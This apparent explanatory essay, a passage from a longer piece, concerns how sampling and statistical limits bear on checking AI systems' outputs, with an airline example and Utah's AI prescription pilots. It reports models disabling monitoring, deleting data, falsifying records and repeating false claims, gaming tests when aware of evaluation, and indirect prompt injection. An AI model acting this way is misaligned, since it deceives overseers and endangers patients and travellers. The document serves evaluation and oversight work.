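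By the 3/n rule, 300 clean summaries still allow a failure rate of up to 1%, or 100 bad summaries a month. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, or one bad summary a month, staff would need about 30,000 clean summaries in a row, which is three months of the AI system's output and would take 3,000 hours to read. Even a system with half the allowed failure rate, or one bad summary in 20,000, would produce 30,000 clean summaries in a row only 22% of the time.

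AI developers do measure failures this rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's records. An AI monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replayed turns, or 0.063%, for severe misbehaviour, which includes disabling monitoring systems and deleting stored data without asking. The older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags on the same tasks, a difference too large to be explained by chance. If OpenAI had replayed only 300 tasks, it would have had an 83% chance of seeing no flags for Astra, a 67% chance of seeing none for Sol, and a better-than-even chance of seeing none for either model.

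### Failures that come in groups

The 3/n rule also assumes that the summaries fail independently. Suppose the 300 summaries cover 30 groups of ten similar reports, with each group written by one mechanic about one kind of fault. If the AI system misreads a mechanic's abbreviation once, it will probably misread it again. With an overall failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.2 within groups, if one summary is bad, any other summary in its group has about a 21% chance of being bad.

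Survey statisticians correct for this with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, states as follows, with ρ for the correlation and n for the number of items in a group:

Design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

For the airline this is 1 + 0.2 × 9, or 2.8. The 300 summaries therefore give about as much information as 107 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 2.8%, or 280 bad summaries a month. The correction is approximate and rather cautious here. If the summaries are correlated because the AI system gets about a fifth of them wrong in some groups and none wrong in the others, the exact limit is about 2.3%.

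Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the adjustment as a "sliding scale". If all ten summaries in a group always succeeded or failed together, each group would count as one observation, and 30 groups without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Miller's formula doesn't help when a sample has no failures, because it calculates the error from differences between scores. With 300 perfect scores, it gives an error of zero, even though the airline can't be certain that the AI system never fails. *Position* (2025) argues against normal-curve intervals for AI tests with fewer than a few hundred items, but identifies no ready-made classical method for small grouped samples.

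The airline can avoid much of the problem by sampling reports from many mechanics, aircraft and days. Summarising the same 30 reports ten times each would not help, because the summaries would still cover only 30 reports.

### Reports that the sample did not contain

The failure rate also depends on the mix of reports. Suppose the AI system writes bad summaries for 0.5% of short reports and 8% of long ones. If 5% of reports are long, about 88 summaries a month are bad. If a hard winter raises the share of long reports to 20%, the number rises to 200.

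A sample can also miss a rare kind of report. If one report in 500 describes a lightning strike, the planners get 20 of these a month, but a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none. The AI system could fail on every lightning strike, and the airline's sample could still show no errors.

Some inputs also come from people who want the system to fail. A contractor hiding late work could add a sentence to a report telling the AI system to leave out a defect. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the model reads. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks of this kind on Astra, allowing 15 attempts per scenario. OpenAI estimates the success rate at 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking the system's work on ordinary reports reveals very little about its resistance to such attacks, because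 an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until it works and then use that version every time.

### Choosing which summaries to read

The airline can spend its 30 hours of reading in several ways. Random sampling gives every summary the same chance of selection. Stratified sampling divides the summaries into kinds and takes a set number from each, and risk-based sampling favours those that seem most likely to be bad or would do the most harm. For the earlier example of a month with 9,500 short reports and 500 long ones, they compare as follows:

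| How staff choose 300 summaries | What a clean result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At random | At most 1% bad overall, but up to 18% among long reports | Few examples of rare kinds |
| 150 short, 150 long | At most 2% bad among each kind | A looser limit on short reports, which are most of the total |
| The 300 that an AI grader finds most suspicious | The most suspicious summaries are good | No limit on failures that the grader can't recognise |

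Stratified sampling cuts the possible number of bad summaries among the long reports from 90 to 10, but allows up to 190 among the short ones. This is a good trade if mechanics write long reports mainly about serious problems. Stratifying works only for kinds of report that somebody has thought of, so lightning strikes need their own group or they will be as scarce in the sample as before.

Risk-based sampling is the best way to find failures. With the error rates assumed earlier for the airline's AI grader, staff would find about 23 bad summaries in 300 that the grader flags, and about six in 300 chosen at random. OpenAI's more elaborate method, LASER, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth examining.

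But 23 bad summaries in 300 does not mean that the AI system fails 8% of the time. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on some of its safety tests don't represent ordinary use, because it built those tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly. The airline could read 200 suspicious summaries to find and fix errors, and 100 random ones to estimate the error rate. Even if all 100 were good, the result would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 3%.

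### Forecasting failures that no sample contains

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that companies now use these models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent afterwards. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such events from a small test. The same query can give a good answer 999 times and a bad one the next time, so their method uses each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. Two queries that both gave a good answer once may have very different values of p.

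The method has four steps:

1. Collect some hundreds of queries from the same source as the later ones.
2. Estimate p for each query, either by running it many times or from the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert the ten highest values into scores, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter when there are many more queries.

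Suppose the airline finds that one report in 100 has at least a 0.01% (10⁻⁴) chance of a bad summary, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance. The exponent shrank by a quarter, from −4 to −3, when the share of reports became ten times smaller. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold drop. The forecast is therefore 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, for the worst report in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

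Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used another model to write 100,000 queries for each substance. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

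A factor of ten is still a wide margin, because the airline would plan differently for one bad summary in 1,000 than for one in 100. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries, and the tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. More importantly, Jones and colleagues assume that the later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, and say they did not study changes in the source or attackers who adapt. The airline could therefore use their method to forecast the worst result among ordinary reports, but not the effects of the hard winter or the contractor.

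It would also take a lot of work. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single step. But a bad summary can take many forms, so the airline would have to generate perhaps 100 summaries of each of 1,000 reports and judge all 100,000. Its AI grader is too inaccurate to do that.

Later methods mostly estimate the failure rate for a fixed prompt instead. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) start with a model that its developer has trained further to make some failure rare. They work out how this training changed the model's word probabilities, then reverse the change and keep going in that direction until the failure is common enough to count. From this higher failure rate, they calculate the rate in the real model.

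In the main example from Reichherzer and colleagues, a model has to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through its timing. Two thousand attempts typically contain no failure, but that doesn't give a failure rate. With about 1,000 checked outputs, their method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, which would otherwise take hundreds of thousands of outputs. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct measurement.

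That is much better than a factor of ten, but the method needs the complete word probabilities of both versions of the model, which a developer has and an airline usually doesn't. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and spends more of the computing budget on unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. It too needs access, in this case to the model's internal activity.

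*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a weakness shared by methods that make failures artificially common. If the altered model rarely fails in a way that the real one sometimes does, the estimate can be badly wrong even when researchers have collected plenty of failures. In the airline's case, a model altered to omit defects more often might do so mainly in long reports, while the real one omits them mainly when the mechanic uses an unusual abbreviation.

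### Models that can tell a test from real use

Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to run differently in tests, but language models can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and also for its tendency to mention or act on the difference.

AI models' ability to tell tests from real conversations is well established. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, who showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts of both kinds. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model rated the test as more test-like up to 83% of the time, and up to 95% when the transcripts showed an AI agent at work. The exact figures are doubtful, because *EvalDetectBench* found that scores also depend on how the question is asked and which model wrote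 the transcripts.

Training can strengthen the tendency. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported an experimental training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. A later post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), states that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

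Most measurements count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Some of the figures below come from OpenAI's Astra card. Others come from UK AI Security Institute tests cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). The rest come from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study of six OpenAI models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the study's numbers.

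| Model | Setting | Mentions a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Several models | Original coding work at OpenAI | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replay of that work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replay of that work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests for deception | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute's tests | 11.0% |
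| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute's tests | 2.3% |
| Six OpenAI models | Test of respect for warnings | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six | Comparable live use | 4.6% to 23.5% |

The fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 probably isn't progress. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less but was better at spotting them. When the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had been in a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The figures in the table are therefore lower limits.

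Newer models continue the trend. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post from November 2026, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports much higher awareness in Google's newest model too, with conflicting evidence on whether this awareness affects the results. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness, which is "not always verbalized".

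### Whether awareness changes what models do

If a model notices that it is being tested, this matters to the airline only if it changes the output, and the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic found only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

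Hsu and Arnesen found a difference in the opposite direction when they compared a test of whether coding agents respect warnings and access restrictions with similar situations in live use. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The most important factor seems to have been what the agents thought was being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where their reasoning correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% where it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they ignored warnings they mistook for planted tricks.

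Hsu and Arnesen also changed the instructions directly. Telling the agents only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The tests matched the live cases only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, together with the result for Fable 5.2, the study means that we can't correct a test score by subtracting a standard amount for awareness of being tested, because the error can go either way.

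Discarding the tests that a model recognised doesn't solve the problem either, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and real ones. But this is an average difference between two sets of prompts, so it doesn't show whether a model took a particular prompt for a test.

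To study single cases, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried reliably predicted the sign from the model's internal activity.

The same experiment suggests that the airline has less to worry about than a safety laboratory. Without special instructions, the model added the sign to 90.8% of answers on a well-known multiple-choice exam, but to only 0.7% on instruction-following tasks and 7.7% in ordinary conversations. Recognizing a test depended on obvious cues, and a real maintenance report contains few of them. A safety laboratory's test may give an AI agent much stronger cues, such as an unguarded password in an unusually tidy computer system.

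### Samples before and after release

A vendor's test results from before release are the weakest evidence for the airline. The vendor chose the inputs and the model may have recognised them as tests, so the 3/n rule limits the failure rate only under test conditions. Apollo believes that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in its own work on Astra are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because rates of test awareness were high and the time for testing was short.

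Replaying real work is better. In OpenAI's replay, each model continued a real conversation from the company's records, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A judge model, shown the original and the replay side by side, picked Astra's replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. When OpenAI left out the cases in which either model mentioned that it might be in a test, Astra received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all cases. So stated awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain Astra's advantage, although unstated awareness might.

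OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes replays among its methods, and according to Infobae the company warns that inconsistent answers from the simulated tools can reveal that even a replay is a test. The airline's audit set has the same weakness. If the stored reports carry last year's dates and the AI system looks up their parts in this year's catalogue, the mismatch could show the system that it is being tested.

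The airline can avoid most of this by drawing an unannounced sample from its live summaries. The AI system writes all 10,000 summaries before a random number generator picks the 300 that staff will read. The choice can't influence how they were written, so the checked and unchecked summaries come from the same conditions even if the model sometimes suspects a test. The sample also contains this month's mix of reports and whatever attacks mechanics or contractors have tried, though it may miss the rare ones.

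The drawback of sampling is that staff find errors only after the AI system has begun real work. Even if the airline held back the sampled summaries until someone had read them, the rest would already be with the planners. To find errors earlier, the airline could have the AI system summarise each day's reports before the first release, while the planners keep using the full reports. This trial would be equivalent to the production run before part approval.

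### Records that an AI system writes

The conclusion also depends on true records. The software around an AI system can store every report and summary automatically, so basic records are easy to keep. But they may be false when the AI system reports on its own work. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 attempts, and it repeated the false claims to a person in some follow-up questioning. A check of 300 attempts would have missed all 17 cases 60% of the time. Infobae reports that OpenAI's audits found models that fabricated records without telling the user.

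If the airline asks its AI system to confirm that it looked up every part number in the catalogue, the confirmation is about as reliable as a strength certificate from Sapa's laboratory, because the system that wrote the summary also wrote the confirmation. A log from the catalogue would be much better evidence, as long as the AI system can't edit it.

Honest mistakes can also make a score wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a test of health advice nearly three weeks after publishing them, because it had set up the test wrongly. If the airline keeps the summaries and settings from each run, someone else can repeat the check and could find such a mistake, which they couldn't do from the score alone.

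### The comparison with human work

A defender of sampling could reply that the airline already releases human work this way. If people wrote the summaries, a supervisor would read a few each week and trust the rest. People make mistakes too, get tired, and take more care when they know someone is watching, so it seems unfair to require 30,000 clean samples of an AI system's work but not of a clerk's.

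The reply is right about the average failure rate. If the clerks get 2% of summaries wrong and the AI system gets 1% wrong, refusing the AI system because it might fail makes little sense. But two processes with the same average can carry very different risks. Suppose 200 reports a month contain an abbreviation that means "repair postponed", and each writer, whether a clerk or the AI system, has a 5% chance of taking it to mean "repair done". If ten clerks learned the job separately and share the reports equally, the airline can expect ten bad summaries a month, and the chance that half or more of the clerks make the mistake is below one in 10,000. With one AI system, the airline can also expect ten on average, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 200.

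Shared faults are easier to catch if the reports that trigger them are common. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one of the 200 reports, and the summaries of all 200 would be wrong. If only one clerk in ten made the mistake, 20 summaries would be bad, and the sample would miss all of them 55% of the time. The airline can also correct the AI system once for all reports, but it would have to find and retrain the clerk.

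The advantage disappears for rare reports. If only five reports a month contain the abbreviation, the sample misses all five 86% of the time, and the AI system may get every one wrong every month. Clerks can share faults too, for example if they all learned from the same manual, but a model's faults spread much more widely. If 20 airlines used the same model, planners at all 20 could be working from the same error, and each airline would have only five cases a month in which to notice it. If the airlines or the vendor collected the errors in one place, they would have 100 cases a month.

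## Rules that approve an AI system and then limit checking

Utah is trying a plan similar to the airline's for medical decisions. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions. At first a doctor checks every renewal, and if the results are good enough, doctors will eventually check only 5% to 10% of them. State and federal law don't technically let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

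The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lasts 12 months and can be extended once. The state promises only not to enforce certain licensing rules while Doctronic keeps to its proposal, so the agreement isn't formally an approval. In practice it works much like qualification, because doctors will check later prescription renewals less if the early ones are good.

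### A yes-or-no decision

The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The system checks a database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and the system compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

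This output is much narrower than a maintenance summary. The drug and dose are already fixed, so the system only decides whether to renew the prescription or ask a doctor. One renewal is therefore better evidence about the next renewal than one summary is about the next summary, although every patient's history is different. The main requirement, that a renewal be clinically appropriate, is harder to check because it depends on professional judgment, and two doctors may disagree. The airline's rule that a summary leave out nothing important also depends on professional judgment.

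The range of drugs makes the task less uniform. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list in the agreement includes vitamin D and melatonin, but also apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. A mistaken renewal could cause serious bleeding if the drug is a blood thinner, but will rarely hurt anyone if it is vitamin D.

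### The first 250 patients

The agreement reduces checking in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

In the first phase, the agreement requires doctors to review prescriptions for 250 patients in total, with no minimum for any drug or class. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter rule, under which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so that rule would require at least 2,250 reviews.

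The difference matters because 250 patients is only slightly more than one per drug. Even 250 clean cases could not rule out a failure rate of about 1.2%, and most of them would involve common drugs. If one request in 500 is for flecainide, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 250 patients asks for it. The system could then start renewing flecainide on its own before any doctor had checked how it handles the drug.

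Accounts of the second phase also differ. Under the agreement, doctors review every decision for 1,000 patients, but according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will sample 10% of cases. If each patient made one request, sampling would cut reviews from 1,000 to about 100. The state can amend the proposal in writing, so the plan may have changed, or one account may be wrong.

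By the third phase, review may also come too late. Doctors review the sample monthly, so they may read a 30-day renewal after the patient has taken the last pill. They can't take back the drug at that point, whereas a bracket shop that finds a bad part can quarantine the parts it still has.

The sample may also be small. Suppose the system issues 2,000 renewals a month and 20 are wrong. Doctors who review 5% of renewals will see none of the 20 about 36% of the time, and doctors who review 10% will see none about 12% of the time. RTX's sampling plan for aircraft parts sends a supplier back to full inspection after one bad part. Utah's agreement has no automatic return to fuller review, although the state can demand changes or end the trial at any time.

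It also sets no pass mark for moving forward. For phase one, it lists three measures without a number that Doctronic has to reach on any of them: the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy successfully. The approval rate is an odd measure of safety, because a system can raise it by being less careful. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, which leaves the decision to the regulators' judgment.

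They have been cautious so far. In October 2026, nine months after the launch, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The trial has therefore produced evidence about the AI's recommendations, but not yet about what happens when nobody checks them first.

### Five months of results

The state published results from the first five months in May. Scaled to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

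| The AI's decision | The doctors' verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agrees | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wants more information, second doctor would renew | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor would renew yet | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agrees | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor finds this too cautious | 87 |

The actual sample was small. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review, as Fierce Healthcare reports.

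The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Before the trial, Doctronic had given the state a higher figure from its study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable, so using the study to predict renewals was like submitting measurements of one part to get a different part approved.

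The state also reports that at least one of two doctors accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. This figure is less informative than it looks, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise it. A factory would raise its yield in the same way if it remeasured only its rejected brackets. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals in the first row and objected to 5% of them, another 33 would be in dispute.

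One can also treat the AI and the first doctor as two inspectors judging the same parts. If "too cautious" means that the doctor would have approved the renewal, the AI and the doctor agreed on about 85% of requests, with a kappa of about 0.61. Both figures are too low to pass Pratt & Whitney's test for pass/fail checks.

The AI may have been right in some of the other 15%. The second doctor agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the renewals that the first doctor questioned, so the doctors' own judgments are inconsistent. A better test would have two doctors judge the same requests separately, without seeing the AI's recommendation. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the AI, a target of 99% agreement would make little sense.

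### What the reviewing doctor can't see

The doctors based their verdicts on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, or the patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the doctor would probably accept the renewal too, just as a second operator using the same badly calibrated probe would get the same wrong measurement.

A patient's electronic health record could expose some of these omissions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make access to the record a condition of the trial, and compares this with what clinicians normally know when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair to Doctronic, whose proposal points out that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient, but measuring errors requires better information than routine work does. The state could require the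 full record only for a random sample of cases, much as a factory measures a few parts on a more accurate machine than the one used on the shop floor.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But doctors had approved every renewal by then, so the lack of reported incidents doesn't show how safe the AI is without them. The cases in which the AI and the doctors disagreed are more useful evidence about the AI alone. Doctronic's analyses rated the risk in these cases from none to "minor-to-moderate".

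The same update mentions a red-team report, in which outsiders tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The state thinks the trial's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. Excluding controlled substances also removes the strongest motive for cheating. But patients, unlike aluminium, can change their behaviour when the checking changes. As long as a doctor approves every renewal, someone who lies to get a drug has to fool both the AI and the doctor. From phase two they have to fool only the AI, and more people may try once they learn this.

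Utah's sample is better than most AI tests in one respect. It consists of requests from real patients, and the AI makes its recommendation before a doctor looks at the case. This supports the premise well that the maker produced the sample in the same way as later outputs, at least for honest patients.

### Tuning the system

The premise that the process stays the same has much weaker support. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors have found some of its decisions too cautious. In the data sheet quoted by TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state calls overcaution appropriate in a new system and says it isn't rushing to reduce it.

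Suppose Doctronic loosens the system so that it renews 60 of the 87 requests it was too cautious about, but also 20 of the 193 it was right to pass to a doctor. It would then recommend 800 renewals instead of 720, and the first doctor would question 85 instead of 65. The share questioned would rise only from 9% to 10.6%, which would be hard to detect in a small sample, even though the 20 additional questioned renewals are for patients who, in a doctor's opinion, needed a doctor.

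Under AS9102, a shop that edits one line of a drilling program must consider whether it needs new evidence. The rule for Doctronic is less clear. The company must follow its proposal and get written approval to change it, but the proposal doesn't specify a version of the model. It also lists regular updates to the safety parameters and the use of clinical outcomes to train the AI as features of the system. Doctronic could therefore retrain the model and plausibly claim that it was still following the approved process. The agreement doesn't set a number of new reviews after such an update, so some of the first 250 patients may have dealt with a different version from the one that later acts alone.

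According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, fears that once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the system first faced.

Utah could deal with much of this with little extra work. The proposal includes a log of every decision, so Doctronic could run each new version on cases that doctors have already judged and send them only the decisions that changed. This would miss some errors, because the stored conversations contain only answers to the questions that the old version asked. Reviewing a few dozen new patients' cases after each update would help catch these errors.

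### Who objected, and who is responsible

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires reassessing the patient, looking for side effects and adjusting the dose if necessary.

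The state refused the next day. Its main reason was that a doctor reviewed every renewal, which kept the trial at the normal standard of care. This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the later phases, in which a doctor reviews prescriptions afterward or not at all. The state offered to go through the data with the board, and the two have since set up a joint working group.

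Responsibility for mistakes is another weak point. In part approval, someone signs a warrant and is responsible for the parts. Under Utah's agreement, an injured patient can still sue Doctronic, though Mello finds the contract unclear on Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The state won't discipline a clinician who was only the named prescriber and had no contact with the patient, so the name on the prescription may belong to someone who never looked at the case.

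John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards it would need to practise medicine alone, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The Utah results don't settle the question, because they measure agreement with doctors, and neither the AI's patients nor a comparison group has yet been followed long enough to show who is healthier. Three months into the trial, the state had no robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

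### Three newer agreements

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more trials, which seem to address some of the criticism. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes them.

Nolla Health's system prescribes acne treatments. It scores the patient's skin from photographs and picks one of eight creams or gels, including for patients who have never had a prescription for acne. A doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the check comes afterwards, once a week. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. (Holland & Knight specifies two doctors for the first phase, while HealthDay mentions one.)

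Unlike Doctronic, Nolla has a numerical target. To move to the next phase, its system must agree with the reviewing doctor at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who shouldn't get the drug and whom the AI must send to a doctor. Doctronic's results from its first five months would fail the 95% test if only the first doctor's verdict counted, but would pass if either doctor's approval were enough, so Utah needs to define agreement carefully.

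With 100 patients, the 95% test is reasonably good at catching a poor system. A system that doctors disagreed with 10% of the time would pass only about 6% of the time. But a system exactly at the target would fail about 38% of the time.

The rule about hard stops may prove less, although it sounds stricter. If only five of the 100 patients have a reason not to get the drug, such as an allergy, a perfect result is compatible with a system that misses up to 45% of such patients. Nolla could get a much better estimate by adding a few hundred invented patients with known hard stops, much as the airline would plant errors to test its AI grader. The invented patients should closely resemble real ones, or the system might do better on them than it would in use.

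August AI's trial is more like Doctronic's. Its system renews existing prescriptions for stable adults with chronic conditions, from an initial list of about 148 drugs. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, the list sorts drugs by risk and the trial begins with the safer ones. The trial also has better links to health records, clearer rules on liability and an outside evaluation. Starting with low-risk drugs limits the harm from early mistakes. But good results on antihistamines, for example, would be weak evidence about blood thinners, so each risk group needs its own sample.

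Expect Fitness's system has the broadest task. It reads a questionnaire about pelvic floor problems, assigns a diagnosis code and drafts an individual exercise plan, which a physical therapist reviews in the first phase. A plan is much more like a maintenance summary than a renewal is, because it can go wrong in many ways and each patient needs something different. The first plans are therefore weaker evidence of how good later ones will be, which strengthens the case for continuing to check every plan.

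The reviewers are becoming more independent too. Nolla met the licensing board before its trial began, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. Utah is setting up a network of outside evaluators. These changes support the premises about measurements and records, which in Doctronic's trial depended mostly on the company and its own doctors. They give less support to the premise that the process stays the same, unless the evaluators also learn when a company changes its model.

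In all four trials, the state's waiver covers only the service described in the agreement. A company that wanted its system to start prescribing injections would need new permission. This limit doesn't settle the harder question of whether a company needs new permission to offer the same service with a retrained model.

| | Doctronic | August AI | Nolla Health | Expect Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
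| What the AI decides | Whether to renew one of about 190 drugs | Whether to renew one of about 148 drugs | Which of eight acne treatments to prescribe | Diagnosis code and exercise plan |
| Checked before release | First 250 patients | Every renewal at first | First 100 patients | Every plan at first |
| Checked afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, then 5% to 10% a month | Renewals in later phases | Next 400 patients, then at least 10% a month | Depends on the state's approval |
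| Condition for checking less | "Consistent safety", no pass mark | Written approval from the state | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Written approval from the state |
| Needs new permission | Any other service, or a change to the proposal | Any other service | Any other service | Any other service |
| Premise with the best support | The sample comes from real use | The measurements, through outside evaluation | The measurements, through independent oversight | The sample comes from real use |
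| Premise most in doubt | The process stays the same | The sample predicts the rest, for rarer drugs | The sample predicts the rest, for hard stops | Every output follows one design |
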